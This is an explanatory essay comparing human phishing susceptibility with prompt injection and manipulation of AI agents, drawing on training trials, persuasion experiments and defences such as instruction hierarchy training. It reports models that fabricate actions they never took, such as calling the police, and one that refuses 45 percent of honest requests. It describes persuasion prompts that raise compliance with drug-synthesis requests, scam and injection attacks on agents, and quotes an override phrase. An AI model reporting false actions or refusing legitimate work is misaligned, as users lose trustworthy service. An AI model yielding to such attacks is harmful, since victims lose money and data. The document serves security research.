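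Complete resistance may be the wrong standard for comparing models with people. A reader of Schneier's essay objected that human assistants fall for tricks too. Schneier replied that the interesting questions were how often people and AI assistants each make mistakes, and whether they make the same kinds.

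## Comparing models with people who face social engineering

Many people who fall for phishing emails could explain what a phishing email is. Instruction-data confusion is similar in that a model can identify the real instruction when asked and still act on a different one.

The two mistakes differ in another way. An employee who pays a forged invoice is wrong about who sent it or whether its claims are true, but not wrong to treat an email as a possible instruction, because managers do give instructions by email. The closest match in a model is the travel refund with the forged approval. The translated question is a weaker match because nobody lied.

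### Why people click when they know better

Arun Vishwanath, a communication researcher, and colleagues presented the Suspicion, Cognition and Automaticity Model (SCAM) in *Suspicion, cognition, and automaticity model of phishing susceptibility* (2016) to explain why knowledge often fails to protect people. In this model, people resist a phishing email if they become suspicious, and whether they do depends partly on how they read it. In systematic processing, they examine the content and compare it with what they know. In heuristic processing, they rely on a quick cue, such as a familiar logo. According to *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, people who think online risks are high use quick cues less and become suspicious more easily. Email habits are a separate influence, since someone who answers messages as they arrive may respond without really considering the content.

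Vishwanath and colleagues tested the model in two experiments with simulated phishing attacks. *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists their path coefficients, which estimate how strongly one factor is related to another. Systematic processing was linked to more suspicion in both experiments (0.32 and 0.24). Heuristic processing was linked to less suspicion in the second (−0.17), but not reliably in the first (−0.04).

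Habits may matter more than careful reading. *Examining the Distinct Antecedents of E-Mail Habits* (Vishwanath, 2015) reports another simulated attack, in which systematic processing reduced people's susceptibility only slightly, while heuristic processing and email habits together made them about four times as likely to become victims. University at Buffalo's *Focusing on user habits key to preventing email phishing* (2015) reports Vishwanath's view that email systems, especially on phones, encourage these habits by getting people to check their messages repeatedly.

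Shang and colleagues explain that researchers usually measure the two kinds of processing with a questionnaire after the attack, using statements such as "I skimmed" the message. This weakens the evidence, because people who realise they have been fooled may conclude that they must have skimmed it. Experiments that vary how much attention people have available avoid this problem.

### Phishing detection under mental load

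Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran two online experiments with nearly 1,000 participants, who judged emails while holding something else in memory. According to LeadingAge Ohio's *Beware Phishing Scams* (2025), the experiments compared people remembering eight digits with people remembering two. Those with the heavier load were less accurate.

Memory load had a small effect on accuracy, although Parker (2025), in *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds*, wrote that accuracy "plummeted". *Under Pressure, Even Trained Users Miss the Signs of Phishing* (2025) reports a coefficient of −0.124 for accuracy, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If the coefficient is standardised, memory load explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in accuracy. The coefficient for the quality of people's decisions was −0.066.

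In the second experiment, half of the participants saw a short reminder to watch for phishing before they opened the inbox. The reminder improved their performance (coefficient 0.230) and made the memory load less harmful. It helped more with emails that promised a reward than with emails that threatened a loss. It is less clear which kind is harder to detect without a reminder. Parker reports that threats made people more careful, but a co-author quoted by Binghamton University calls threatening emails the hardest to detect.

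Lu and colleagues attribute the results to how people keep goals in memory. Someone busy with another task may forget that they meant to check for phishing. This resembles goal neglect, which reminders also reduce.

*Press accept to update now* (Williams, Morgan and Joinson, 2017) tested more directly whether knowledge protects busy people. After reading a warning about illegitimate requests, 87 students did a memory task in which they saw a string of nine letters and digits for nine seconds and then wrote it down. In nine of the 36 trials, a message about an urgent software update interrupted them before they could write, and they had to accept or decline it. Three of the messages looked genuine, three imitated a known source but contained a spelling error and a wrong web address, and three named no source. Afterwards the students saw the same messages again, with no time limit, and said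 whether they would normally accept them and why.

| Update message | Accepted during the memory task | Accepted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Looked genuine | 66% | 72% |
| Imitated a known source | 63% | 55% |
| Named no source | 56% | 27% |

The change was statistically reliable only for messages that named no source. The students' sensitivity (d') to the difference between fake and genuine messages, calculated from the average rates, also rose. It went from about 0.26 during the memory task to 1.18 afterwards for messages with no source, and from about 0.08 to 0.45 for imitations. When they had time, the students therefore became better at telling messages apart as well as more willing to decline them.

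On the untimed questions after the memory task, students who said they knew more about scam techniques accepted fewer imitations (a correlation of −0.36). During the memory task, the correlation was only −0.15, which could easily be chance. This suggests that knowledge helps mainly when people have the attention to use it. But the untimed questions always came second, and asking for reasons probably made the students more suspicious, so the lack of a memory task may not be the only cause of the difference.

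Time pressure has a similar effect. In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) asked 224 people to judge emails and found that those who had to respond quickly made more errors.

A model has no obvious equivalent of holding eight digits in memory. But the tests proposed for goal neglect, which add unrelated rules or a reminder, would also work with deceptive emails.

### Persuading a model

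Salespeople and con artists use many of the same techniques. The psychologist Robert Cialdini grouped common ones into seven principles of persuasion. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested whether these principles work on models in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026).

They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, for help making regulated drugs or a controlled ingredient. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt types, or 126,000 in total. Another model rated how far each answer complied, and its ratings agreed well with those of two people.

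| Principle | What it relies on | Compliance, control | Compliance, with the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An earlier, easier request that the model granted | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The standing of the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 54% | 63% |
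| Liking | Praise or similarity | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour done first | 24% | 31% |

Overall, compliance rose from 35.3 to 51.3 percent. Every principle raised it in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. An earlier study by the same group, with the older GPT-4o mini, found a larger increase, from 33.4 to 72.1 percent. That study also used an easier request, so the difference isn't all due to better models.

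Commitment accounts for about a third of the average increase, and leaving it out lowers the average from about 16 points to 12. It may work on models for a different reason than it works on people, who like to seem consistent. The commitment prompts left a granted request in the model's input, and the model may just have continued the pattern, as with the long lists of coloured words.

Meincke and colleagues describe the models as "parahuman", meaning that they respond to social influence as people do. They suggest that models learned these responses from human writing and from training that rewards agreeable answers. Their experiment supports only the claim that persuasion shifts models in the same direction as people. It included no people, so it can't show whether a model is easier or harder to persuade than a person. They also chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and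 sometimes complied, where persuasion could change the response most.

The experiment also doesn't measure instruction-data confusion, because every request came from the user, who is entitled to make requests, and the model only had to decide whether to grant it. A claim of authority seems to have less effect when it appears inside a document. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails, a false claim of authorisation made little difference to how often Llama 3.3 70B replied.

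### Agents that deal with con artists

*SEA*, a benchmark released in November 2026 by He, Han and colleagues, comes closer to an employee's situation. It simulates a phone or computer with more than 30 applications, including payments, messages and a password manager. An agent handles these applications for a user while an attacker, played by GPT-5.4, messages the agent pretending to be a relative, a colleague or an official. The attacker starts with small requests, such as money for parking, and then asks for more. In the standard condition, the attacker can only send messages and has to rely on lies and pressure.

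There are 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, and five measures:

- Attack success is the share of tasks in which the agent makes an unauthorised payment or gives away sensitive information.
- Severity is the amount of money lost, with a separate score for leaked information.
- Verification is the share of the attacker's checkable claims that the agent actually checks.
- Recognition is the turn at which the agent first identifies the attack and keeps refusing.
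- Ungrounded claims are cases where the agent reports an action it never took, such as calling the police.

In a second condition, the attacker's messages also contained direct commands to the agent, for example to drop its safety rules and make the transfer. The table gives results for some of the 11 models on the Chinese tasks.

| Model | Attack success, lies only | Attack success, lies and commands | Claims checked, lies only |
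|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 9.9% |

He and colleagues conclude that resisting manipulation and resisting embedded commands are "orthogonal" abilities, meaning that a model's score on one does not predict its score on the other. The best evidence is that GPT-5.4 ranked second against lies alone but sixth once the attacker added commands, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first. A safety prompt also reduced attack success against GPT-5.4 to 0.6 percent for lies alone, but only to 45.0 percent for lies with commands.

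"Orthogonal" is too strong, however. Across the 11 models, success rates in the two conditions correlate at about 0.65, whereas independent abilities should give a correlation near zero. Some of that correlation is inevitable because both conditions contain the same lies. Separating the abilities would require a third condition, with commands but no lies, which the benchmark doesn't have. Rankings also change with language. In English, lies alone succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 43.1 percent of tasks instead of 18.1, and against Gemini 3.1 in 38.8 percent instead of 52.5. So the results show that particular models can be better at one ability than the other, but not that the two are unrelated.

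He et al. found that attacks succeeded much more often on tasks where the agent had no way to check the attacker's story, and they conclude that being able to check is the main defence. But the attacker in those tasks also knew much more about the user, and agents checked only about one claim in seven on average, so the extra knowledge may explain much of the rise. In the hardest tasks, accomplices confirmed the story when the agent did check, which could fool a careful person too.

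A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too many requests. GPT-5.4 turned down 45 percent of honest requests from real contacts. It resisted about 82 percent of the scams, so it did distinguish the two to some extent, but an employee who refused nearly half of all legitimate requests would not keep the job for long.

### What a comparison with people would need

Neither Meincke and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested people on the same material, and rates from separate studies are hard to compare. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees, who clicked on 12.5 percent of the emails. This rate is not directly comparable with GPT-6's 16.9 percent, because each employee received a single email per campaign, while GPT-6 faced a persistent attacker who changed tactics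 during a long conversation. A click is also less serious than a payment. In the campaigns that asked for login details, only 3 percent of employees submitted them.

People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. The University at Buffalo's *Breakthrough in cybersecurity is no phish story* (2016) reports that Vishwanath sends people simulated attacks because they are far more suspicious in a laboratory than in their own inbox.

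A fair experiment would give office workers and agents the same inbox, job and power to make payments, without telling them it was a test. It would need honest requests as well as fraudulent ones, to distinguish good judgement from a general reluctance to act. Most importantly, it should include commands embedded in material that the worker or agent only has to process, such as a letter to translate. If both fall for forged invoices but only the agents obey the command in the letter, people and models are both vulnerable to deception, and instruction-data confusion is a separate problem.

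### Is prompt injection a kind of social engineering?

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. One example is a 2025 email that was made to look like a follow-up to a meeting and claimed that the recipient's assistant was authorised to process employee records. The email worked half of the time in testing. OpenAI argues that recognising such an email is as hard as recognising a lie, so a filter that looks for malicious text will usually miss it.

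OpenAI therefore recommends treating an agent like a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps refunds and flags suspicious cases. ChatGPT has a similar control that looks for cases where information from a conversation is about to be sent to a third party, then blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it.

Limiting what an agent can do is good advice whether or not the analogy holds, because it also limits the damage from failures that involve no deception. OpenAI's description of the attacks is less well supported. OpenAI says that attackers have added deception because models have become less vulnerable to plain commands as they have improved. But in the benchmark by He and colleagues, adding plain commands to the deception more than doubled the attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-6.

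Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan think models lack much of what protects people. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), they imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would comply, because people judge a request by what they see and hear, who is asking, and what is appropriate in their job. People also have an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop and reconsider when something feels wrong. In their account, a model reduces this context to similarities between texts, and makes the decision itself where a worker would ask the boss.

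The low rate of checking in the benchmark supports the last point, although nobody has measured how often employees would check in the same tasks. An experiment by Williams and colleagues also gives some evidence of the reflex in people. Students spent about half a second longer on update messages that named no source than on genuine ones, and remembered somewhat less of the string afterwards. But they still accepted more than half of those messages, and they hardly slowed down or changed their answers for imitations with errors. The reflex seems to need an obvious trigger, which competent scammers avoid.

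Models sometimes show something similar. Meincke and colleagues found a case where a model's reasoning described the user as trying to "butter me up". Claude Opus 4.6 resisted scams better when the messages contained commands, and He and colleagues suggest that detecting the commands made it more defensive. Schneier and Raghavan also say that flattery regularly fools models, but the prompts based on liking, which included praise, raised compliance by only 7 points. Schneier and Raghavan accept that people are fooled all the time, and that nobody knows how much of the problem comes from the design of models and how much from their training.

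The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* rejects OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams, which the company made in an earlier update about the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The article argues that social engineering exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how models work. People can learn to be careful, but only OpenAI can fix the model, so the comparison makes the failure seem more acceptable than it is.

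The point about responsibility is fair, but human and technical weaknesses overlap. People have limited memory, which scammers exploit by catching them when they are busy. Models made unauthorised payments because of lies, with no injected commands. The Decoder's objection is much stronger for cases like the translated question, which involve neither trust nor a trick. Prompt injection therefore seems to cover two failures: believing a false claim, which people also do, and acting on text that should only have been processed, which has no good counterpart in phishing research.

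### Repeated attempts, identical copies and memory

Even where people and models make the same mistake, an attacker can exploit it more easily in a model. One reason is the number of attempts. If an attack succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works half of the time, like the email in OpenAI's example, would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. One that works 1 percent of the time would have a 63 percent chance over 100 attempts. Real attackers can do better by learning from failures. According to The Decoder, OpenAI trained its own automated attacker to send a candidate injection to a simulator, study how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the text before trying again. A scammer can't test and revise a message this way on a simulation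 of an employee.

A scammer can email many employees at once, though. At the click rate in the university campaigns, an email to 20 people would get at least one click about 93 percent of the time, if they acted independently. But employees also reported 5.6 percent of the emails, so the chance that at least one of the 20 would report it is 69 percent. Each additional recipient increases the scammer's risk of exposure, which isn't true of additional attempts on a private copy of a model.

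Employees also differ from one another. Those who had clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who hadn't, and Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to stable differences between people. A trick that works on one employee may therefore fail on another. Copies of a model have no such differences, so an attack that works reliably on one copy should work on the others in similar conditions. They won't all fail at the same moment, because their surrounding text differs and their output is partly random.

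People and models also differ in memory. A clerk who hears the same story about a missing refund from three customers in one morning will probably become suspicious. A model that handles those customers in separate conversations has no record of the earlier conversations unless the developer provides it. Even within one conversation, the agents in the benchmark often judged each payment separately and missed the escalation. People don't always benefit from memory either. In the university campaigns, clicking once made an employee between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click the next time, after the researchers allowed for stable differences between employees.

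Identical copies give the defender one advantage, because a developer can distribute a fix to every copy, while an employer has to teach each employee separately. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's automated attacker found an email that made the Atlas agent send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. After an update, the agent detected the injection and asked the user what to do.

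## What training achieves with people

People learn to resist a habit slowly, even in the Stroop task, where nobody is trying to deceive them. Practice reduces the interference substantially but rarely removes it. *Training on integrated versus separated Stroop tasks* (MacLeod, 1998) compared several earlier experiments, including the three in the table. The first two used coloured words. In the third, people pressed a left or right key depending on the pitch of a tone and had to ignore which ear it came from.

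| Experiment | Practice | Interference before | Interference after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop (1935) | 8 days | 418 ms | 82 ms | 80% |
| Dulaney and Rogers (1994) | One session | 340 ms | 180 ms | 47% |
| Simon, Craft and Webster (1973) | 5 days | 60 ms | 35 ms | 42% |

The 80 percent figure is probably much too high. Stroop did not measure each day how fast people could name colours without any words, as MacLeod's 1991 review points out. Their time per coloured word fell from 992 to 656 milliseconds, and the 80 percent comes from subtracting the same 574 milliseconds for naming a plain colour from both times. If practice also made people 100 milliseconds faster at naming plain colours, 182 milliseconds of interference would remain, a reduction of only 56 percent.

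MacLeod's training experiments lasted up to ten days, with 288 trials a day. Interference dropped sharply over the first three days and slowly after that, but people kept the same small advantage on congruent words. If that advantage comes from accidentally reading the word, as MacLeod and MacDonald suspect, people went on reading the words throughout training.

It is less clear whether the improvement carries over to new material. In MacLeod's first experiment, students saw the same four colour words every day, so they may only have learned to ignore those four. To find out, an experimenter would have to switch to new words at the end of training. The benefit also seems to depend on how people respond. In 1977, Flowers and Stoup showed people a word inside a coloured rectangle. When people sorted cards by colour, the interference disappeared within two days, but when they named the colours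 aloud, it barely declined.

### What suggestion can do

A single instruction can sometimes reduce Stroop interference more than days of practice. In 2002, Amir Raz and colleagues told people under hypnosis that they would later see the words in a Stroop task as meaningless symbols from a foreign language. Interference disappeared in highly suggestible people but not in others. In 2006, Raz and another group of colleagues found that the suggestion also reduced interference in highly suggestible people without hypnosis. Later experiments have usually found that the suggestion reduces interference but doesn't eliminate it.

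Suggestion doesn't seem to stop people from reading either. In 2012, Maria Augustinova and Ludovic Ferrand added words that bring a colour to mind, such as "sky" printed in green. Suggestion reduced the interference from ordinary colour words but not from these, so people evidently still understood the words. It probably helped them keep the wrong answer from competing with the right one. People can therefore strengthen their control quickly, but an employer couldn't build a training programme on suggestion because most employees are not highly suggestible.

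### Phishing training at work

Much workplace phishing training is "embedded training". The employer sends a simulated phishing email, and anyone who falls for it lands on a page that explains the trick.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. They randomly divided the employees into five groups and sent everyone one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, from a pool of ten. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and the content was either general or about the email that had just fooled them.

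Trained employees clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The choice of email mattered far more, since 1.8 percent of recipients clicked a link in an email about resetting their Outlook account and 30.8 percent clicked one in an email about vacation policy. For the vacation email, the rate was 31.0 percent in the control group and between 29.9 and 32.0 percent in the trained groups.

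A trial needs an untrained group because click rates vary this much between emails. An employer who sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June would see the click rate fall by 29 percentage points, even if nobody had learned anything.

The hospital's compulsory annual course didn't appear to help either. Employees who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it. Because every employee had to take the course, there was no untrained group for comparison, and a benefit that never faded would produce the same result. But such a lasting benefit seems unlikely, because earlier studies found that scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within four to five months of training.

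Embedded training may even do harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months and showed a training page to half of those who fell for a simulated email. The half assigned to training clicked more often than the other half (3,593 times versus 3,087) and took 27 percent more dangerous actions, such as entering a password. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had just protected them from a real attack, although the questionnaire couldn't establish whether this was why they clicked more.

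Training people before they make a mistake has not clearly worked better. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) gave employees of a financial technology company either a lecture and quiz or the same lecture with interactive exercises. They then sent each of 12,511 people one simulated phishing email. The click rate was 10.5 percent among trained employees and 9.8 percent among untrained ones. However, only 462 people were untrained, so chance could have hidden a benefit as large as the one at the hospital.

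Rozema and Davis also graded their emails by difficulty. The click rate rose from 7.0 percent for easy emails to 15.0 percent for hard ones, and training seemed to help with the hard ones. They reject the idea that the effect of training depends on difficulty, even though their test gave a p-value of 0.014, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The result deserves another test with a larger control group, because fewer than 200 untrained people received a hard email if the company assigned emails evenly.

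### A study in which failures halved

In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report a much better result. They sent more than 13,000 simulated emails to about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies over 12 months. Anyone who failed had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate was 8.5 percent in January and averaged 4.2 percent in the last three months of the year.

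The study had no untrained group, so the fall in the failure rate might have had other causes. The emails changed from month to month, and their success rates ranged from zero to 36 percent. Many employees were also on leave in August, when the failure rate was lowest, at 2.8 percent. This comparison therefore can't show whether compulsory training is better than voluntary training.

Tóth and colleagues also found that about 70 percent of people who failed once never failed again, and they attribute this to the feedback. But most people would fail only once even without learning anything. Across the year, 5.1 percent of the emails succeeded, and nobody received more than ten. If each person had a 5.1 percent chance of failing on each of ten emails, the shares would be:

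- At least one failure: 1 − 0.949¹⁰ = 41 percent
- Exactly one failure: 10 × 0.051 × 0.949⁹ = 32 percent

So 78 percent of the people who failed would have failed only once. Real employees differ in how easily they fall for scams, which would lower this figure, but the 70 percent alone is not evidence of learning.

### Who finishes the training

Few employees at the hospital studied the material. They closed between 37 and 51 percent of the training pages immediately, depending on the type, and completed only 24 percent of the sessions. In laboratory studies, which tend to report larger benefits, volunteers have sometimes spent 15 minutes on training.

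Those who completed an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of failing a later test than those who received one but didn't finish it. But people chose whether to finish, so the exercise might not help everybody that much. Suppose careful employees click on 10 percent of phishing emails and hasty employees on 15 percent, and only the careful ones finish the exercise. The finishers would then click a third less often, even if the exercise had taught them nothing.

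Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who completed a static page of advice did no better than those who didn't. But completing an exercise may be a better sign of a careful person than completing a static page, since the exercise required answering every question and the page only required clicking a button at the bottom.

Making people finish the training would remove this problem, and a company in Switzerland tried it with employees who had failed two phishing tests. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement. These employees were the most likely to fall for phishing, so the training might still help others.

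### Reminders and warnings

The same Swiss trial tested whether people benefit from the content of the training or just from hearing that they have failed. It randomly assigned 4,554 employees to nine groups and sent each person three simulated phishing emails, at least two weeks apart. In one group, people who entered their login details saw a training page. In another, they instead received an email the next morning telling them they had failed. The control group received neither. The table covers employees who fell for at least one of the three emails.

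| After a failure | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Email about the failure | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The email worked at least as well as the training page. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training helps mainly by reminding people of the danger, and that its content adds little. In interviews, even employees who had failed repeatedly said they learned nothing new from the training. Sending the training page the next day instead of immediately made no clear difference, and neither did promising a box of chocolates to people who reported a simulated email.

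The figures for all three emails involve very few people, about ten in the control group and one in the training group. Besides reminding the employee, the email also went to their manager and warned that a second failure would lead to compulsory training, so some people may have been more careful because they were embarrassed. But a reminder can evidently work without a threat, since a short notice before opening the inbox also helped people in the experiments by Lu and colleagues.

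The effect of a reminder probably doesn't last long. Earlier research estimated that the effect of a phishing exercise lasts roughly 10 to 30 days, and Lain and colleagues chose gaps between their emails that fell within that period. That may be why embedded training seemed to help in this trial but not in the 15-month one.

A warning on the suspicious email itself is better timed than training. In the 2022 study, some employees saw a warning above each simulated email that it looked suspicious. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the group with a short warning and 1,289 for the group whose warning listed the reasons. The difference between the two warnings was not significant. Warnings had a far larger effect than training did in any of the randomised trials, but a filter had to spot the email first, so employees only had to believe the warning.

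People also respond less to warnings the more often they see them, which psychologists call habituation. In 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues showed people security warnings over a five-day working week while scanning their brains and tracking their eyes. Attention to the warnings declined during the week, although it partly recovered between days. The decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. In a three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps also became less likely to heed warnings about what the apps could access, and changing the warnings' appearance again slowed the decline.

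Employees in the 2022 study received only eight simulated emails in 15 months, so the study is weak evidence of what would happen if warnings appeared every day. The short warnings worked even though they looked like the standard ones in the company's email program, which employees already knew. People are probably more likely to ignore warnings when most are false alarms, because they learn that ignoring them does no harm.

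### Teaching people to pause

Phishing training often teaches rules, such as looking for spelling mistakes or an odd sender address. Jensen, Dinger and colleagues (2017), in *Training to Mitigate Phishing Attacks Using Mindfulness Techniques*, suspected that repeating these rules might eventually stop making people more resistant. They developed mindfulness training that teaches people to pause over a message, think about what it asks for, and check that the request is genuine before acting.

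According to a University of Dayton white paper, about 24 percent of untrained people fell for the phishing email, compared with 11.8 percent after the usual training and 7.5 percent after the usual training plus mindfulness. University of Virginia's *How mindfulness can help prevent hacks and four more cybersecurity tips* puts the advantage of mindfulness at 38 percent, but describes one group trained in mindfulness and another trained in rules. If the mindfulness group received both kinds of training, as the white paper reports, it may have done better partly because it had more training.

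Teaching rules alone halved the failure rate in this experiment, a much larger effect than in any of the big randomised trials. Something about the setting must have favoured training, so an employer shouldn't expect the same percentages. The comparison between the two methods is more useful, and another experiment supports its result. In *Learning Not to Take the Bait*, 453 undergraduates learned either rules or mindfulness, took a test on identifying emails, and received mock phishing emails one week and eight weeks later. Those who learned mindfulness fell for fewer of the mock emails.

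They were also better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones and more cautious in general, so both their sensitivity and their criterion changed. The workplace trials can't separate these two changes because they mainly count clicks on fake emails.

### Repeated mistakes and similar tricks

In Hydari and colleagues' analysis of 192,840 simulated emails at a university, clicking once made people 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click again. Embedded training should have the opposite effect if it teaches people to recognise similar tricks. However, everyone who clicked also saw a training page, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the click from that of the page.

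The researchers recorded which of five cues each email used: authority, urgency, money, curiosity, and references to the university itself. They then measured how similar two successive emails were:

similarity = number of cues in both emails / number of cues in either email

For example, if one email uses authority and urgency and the next uses urgency and curiosity, they share one of three cues, so their similarity is 0.33. When two successive emails shared no cues, clicking on the first raised the chance of clicking on the second by 4.1 points, compared with 11.1 points when they used exactly the same cues. These figures come from the model that gave the upper estimate of 7.1, so the true effects may be smaller.

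The design of the training page seemed to matter too. With a basic page, a click raised the chance of clicking again by 6.2 percentage points. The increase was only 1.3 points when the page addressed the emotions or mental shortcuts the email had exploited, and about zero when it also urged people to report suspicious emails. Repeated clicking was slightly more common with pages that marked the suspicious parts of the email. People who spent at least 20 seconds on a page were more likely to click again than those who left within 10 seconds. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a friendly page with no consequences makes clicking feel safe, which fits the questionnaire answers from the 2022 study.

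The university did not assign these pages at random, though, and each page was paired with one email. The pages about emotions and shortcuts only followed emails that aroused curiosity, and people were less likely to click again after those emails anyway. Some of the pages' apparent benefit may therefore come from the emails.

Urging people to report suspicious emails gives them something definite to do. In the 2022 study, employees with a reporting button kept using it for 15 months, and those who received thanks or confirmation for correct reports used it more. About 10 percent of the reports arrived within five minutes, early enough for a company to warn other staff. Reporting can therefore protect colleagues even if the person reporting gets no better at spotting scams.

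Pausing and reminders have the best support, because researchers have compared groups that received them with groups that didn't. The evidence that concrete actions such as reporting prevent repeated clicks is weaker, since it comes from one university's records. Varying the cues is a reasonable response to the results on similarity, and changing the look of a warning slows habituation. But none of these phishing studies trained one group on varied tricks and another on a single trick, then tested both on a new trick.

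## Which training methods carry over to models

Language models are easier to experiment on than employees. A researcher can copy a model, train each copy on different cases, and test all the copies on a kind of attack that none of them was trained on. Phishing research lacks this experiment. Developers have adapted most of the methods used to train people, and some work far better on models than on people. It is often less clear whether they work for the same reason.

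### Teaching rules

The most important rule for a model to learn is whose instructions take priority. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced instruction hierarchy training in 2024 to teach this rule. They ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs, then trained a model on simulated conflicts between them.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI project, express the rule as a procedure. It starts with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that would satisfy role i, then

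Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the system message requires JSON and the user asks for the word "kiwi" to be included. The model should do both, since the requests are compatible. If the user instead asks for ordinary prose, that conflicts with the JSON requirement, and the model should follow the system message.

This rule, read literally, doesn't prevent instruction-data confusion, because it removes only instructions that conflict with a higher-ranked one. If a user asks for a summary of an email and the email contains a request for confirmation, a model could do both, so under the rule it would send the confirmation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* avoids this by giving tool outputs no authority by default. A model therefore has to learn which sentences are instructions to it, as well as how to rank them, and the tasks in *IH-Challenge* mostly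 teach ranking.

Each task has a high-priority instruction (such as never revealing a PIN), a gap for a lower-priority message, and a short program that grades the response. An attacking model fills the gap with a message designed to make the model in training break the instruction. It can test a draft, get the grade and revise, up to a fixed number of times. The model in training then gives several responses to the finished message, and reinforcement learning makes responses like the ones that passed more likely. The attacks get harder during training because the model they target keeps improving.

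A model could pass many such tasks by refusing whenever a password comes up. Guo and colleagues therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden, such as requests about a password that is not confidential according to the system message. Refusing these requests counts as a failure.

They applied this training to GPT-5 mini:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
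| Resistance to people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Conflicts between system and user messages | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer messages | 86% | 86% |
| Harmless tasks like those in training | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless tasks from another test, TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
| Chat answers that beat those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |

In the TensorTrust results, training made the model both better at telling conflicts from harmless tasks and readier to resist, assuming that the harmless tasks differ from the others only in having no conflict. When the developer's instruction conflicted with the user's, the model followed the developer's in 76 percent of cases before training and 91 percent afterwards. Its failures on harmless tasks rose only from 9 to 10 percent. As a result, d', which measures how well the model tells the cases apart, rose from 2.05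 to 2.62, while c, which is lower when the model is readier to resist, fell from 0.32 to -0.03.

No large workplace trial of phishing training produced a gain like this, but the training that works on models, though called rule training, is practice with feedback. GPT-5 mini made graded attempts against an opponent that kept changing its approach, whereas an employee who takes a course reads a rule and answers a few questions about it. For a model, the closest equivalent to reading a rule is a sentence in the system message, and when Geng and colleagues told models explicitly that system requirements take priority, it helped only somewhat.

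### Practice on examples

StruQ and SecAlign rely on practice more openly. StruQ, which gives the instruction and the data separate channels, trains the model on examples, some of which have a planted instruction in the data. The target is always the right response to the real instruction. If x is the whole input and y⁺ is that response, training reduces

loss = -log P(y⁺ | x)

which simply makes the right response more probable.

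SecAlign also uses the wrong response, y⁻, which a model would give if it obeyed the planted instruction. For a translation task, y⁺ might be the translated question and y⁻ an answer to it. A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model with a frozen copy from before the training:

loss = -log σ( β [ log(P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) - log(P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻)) ] )

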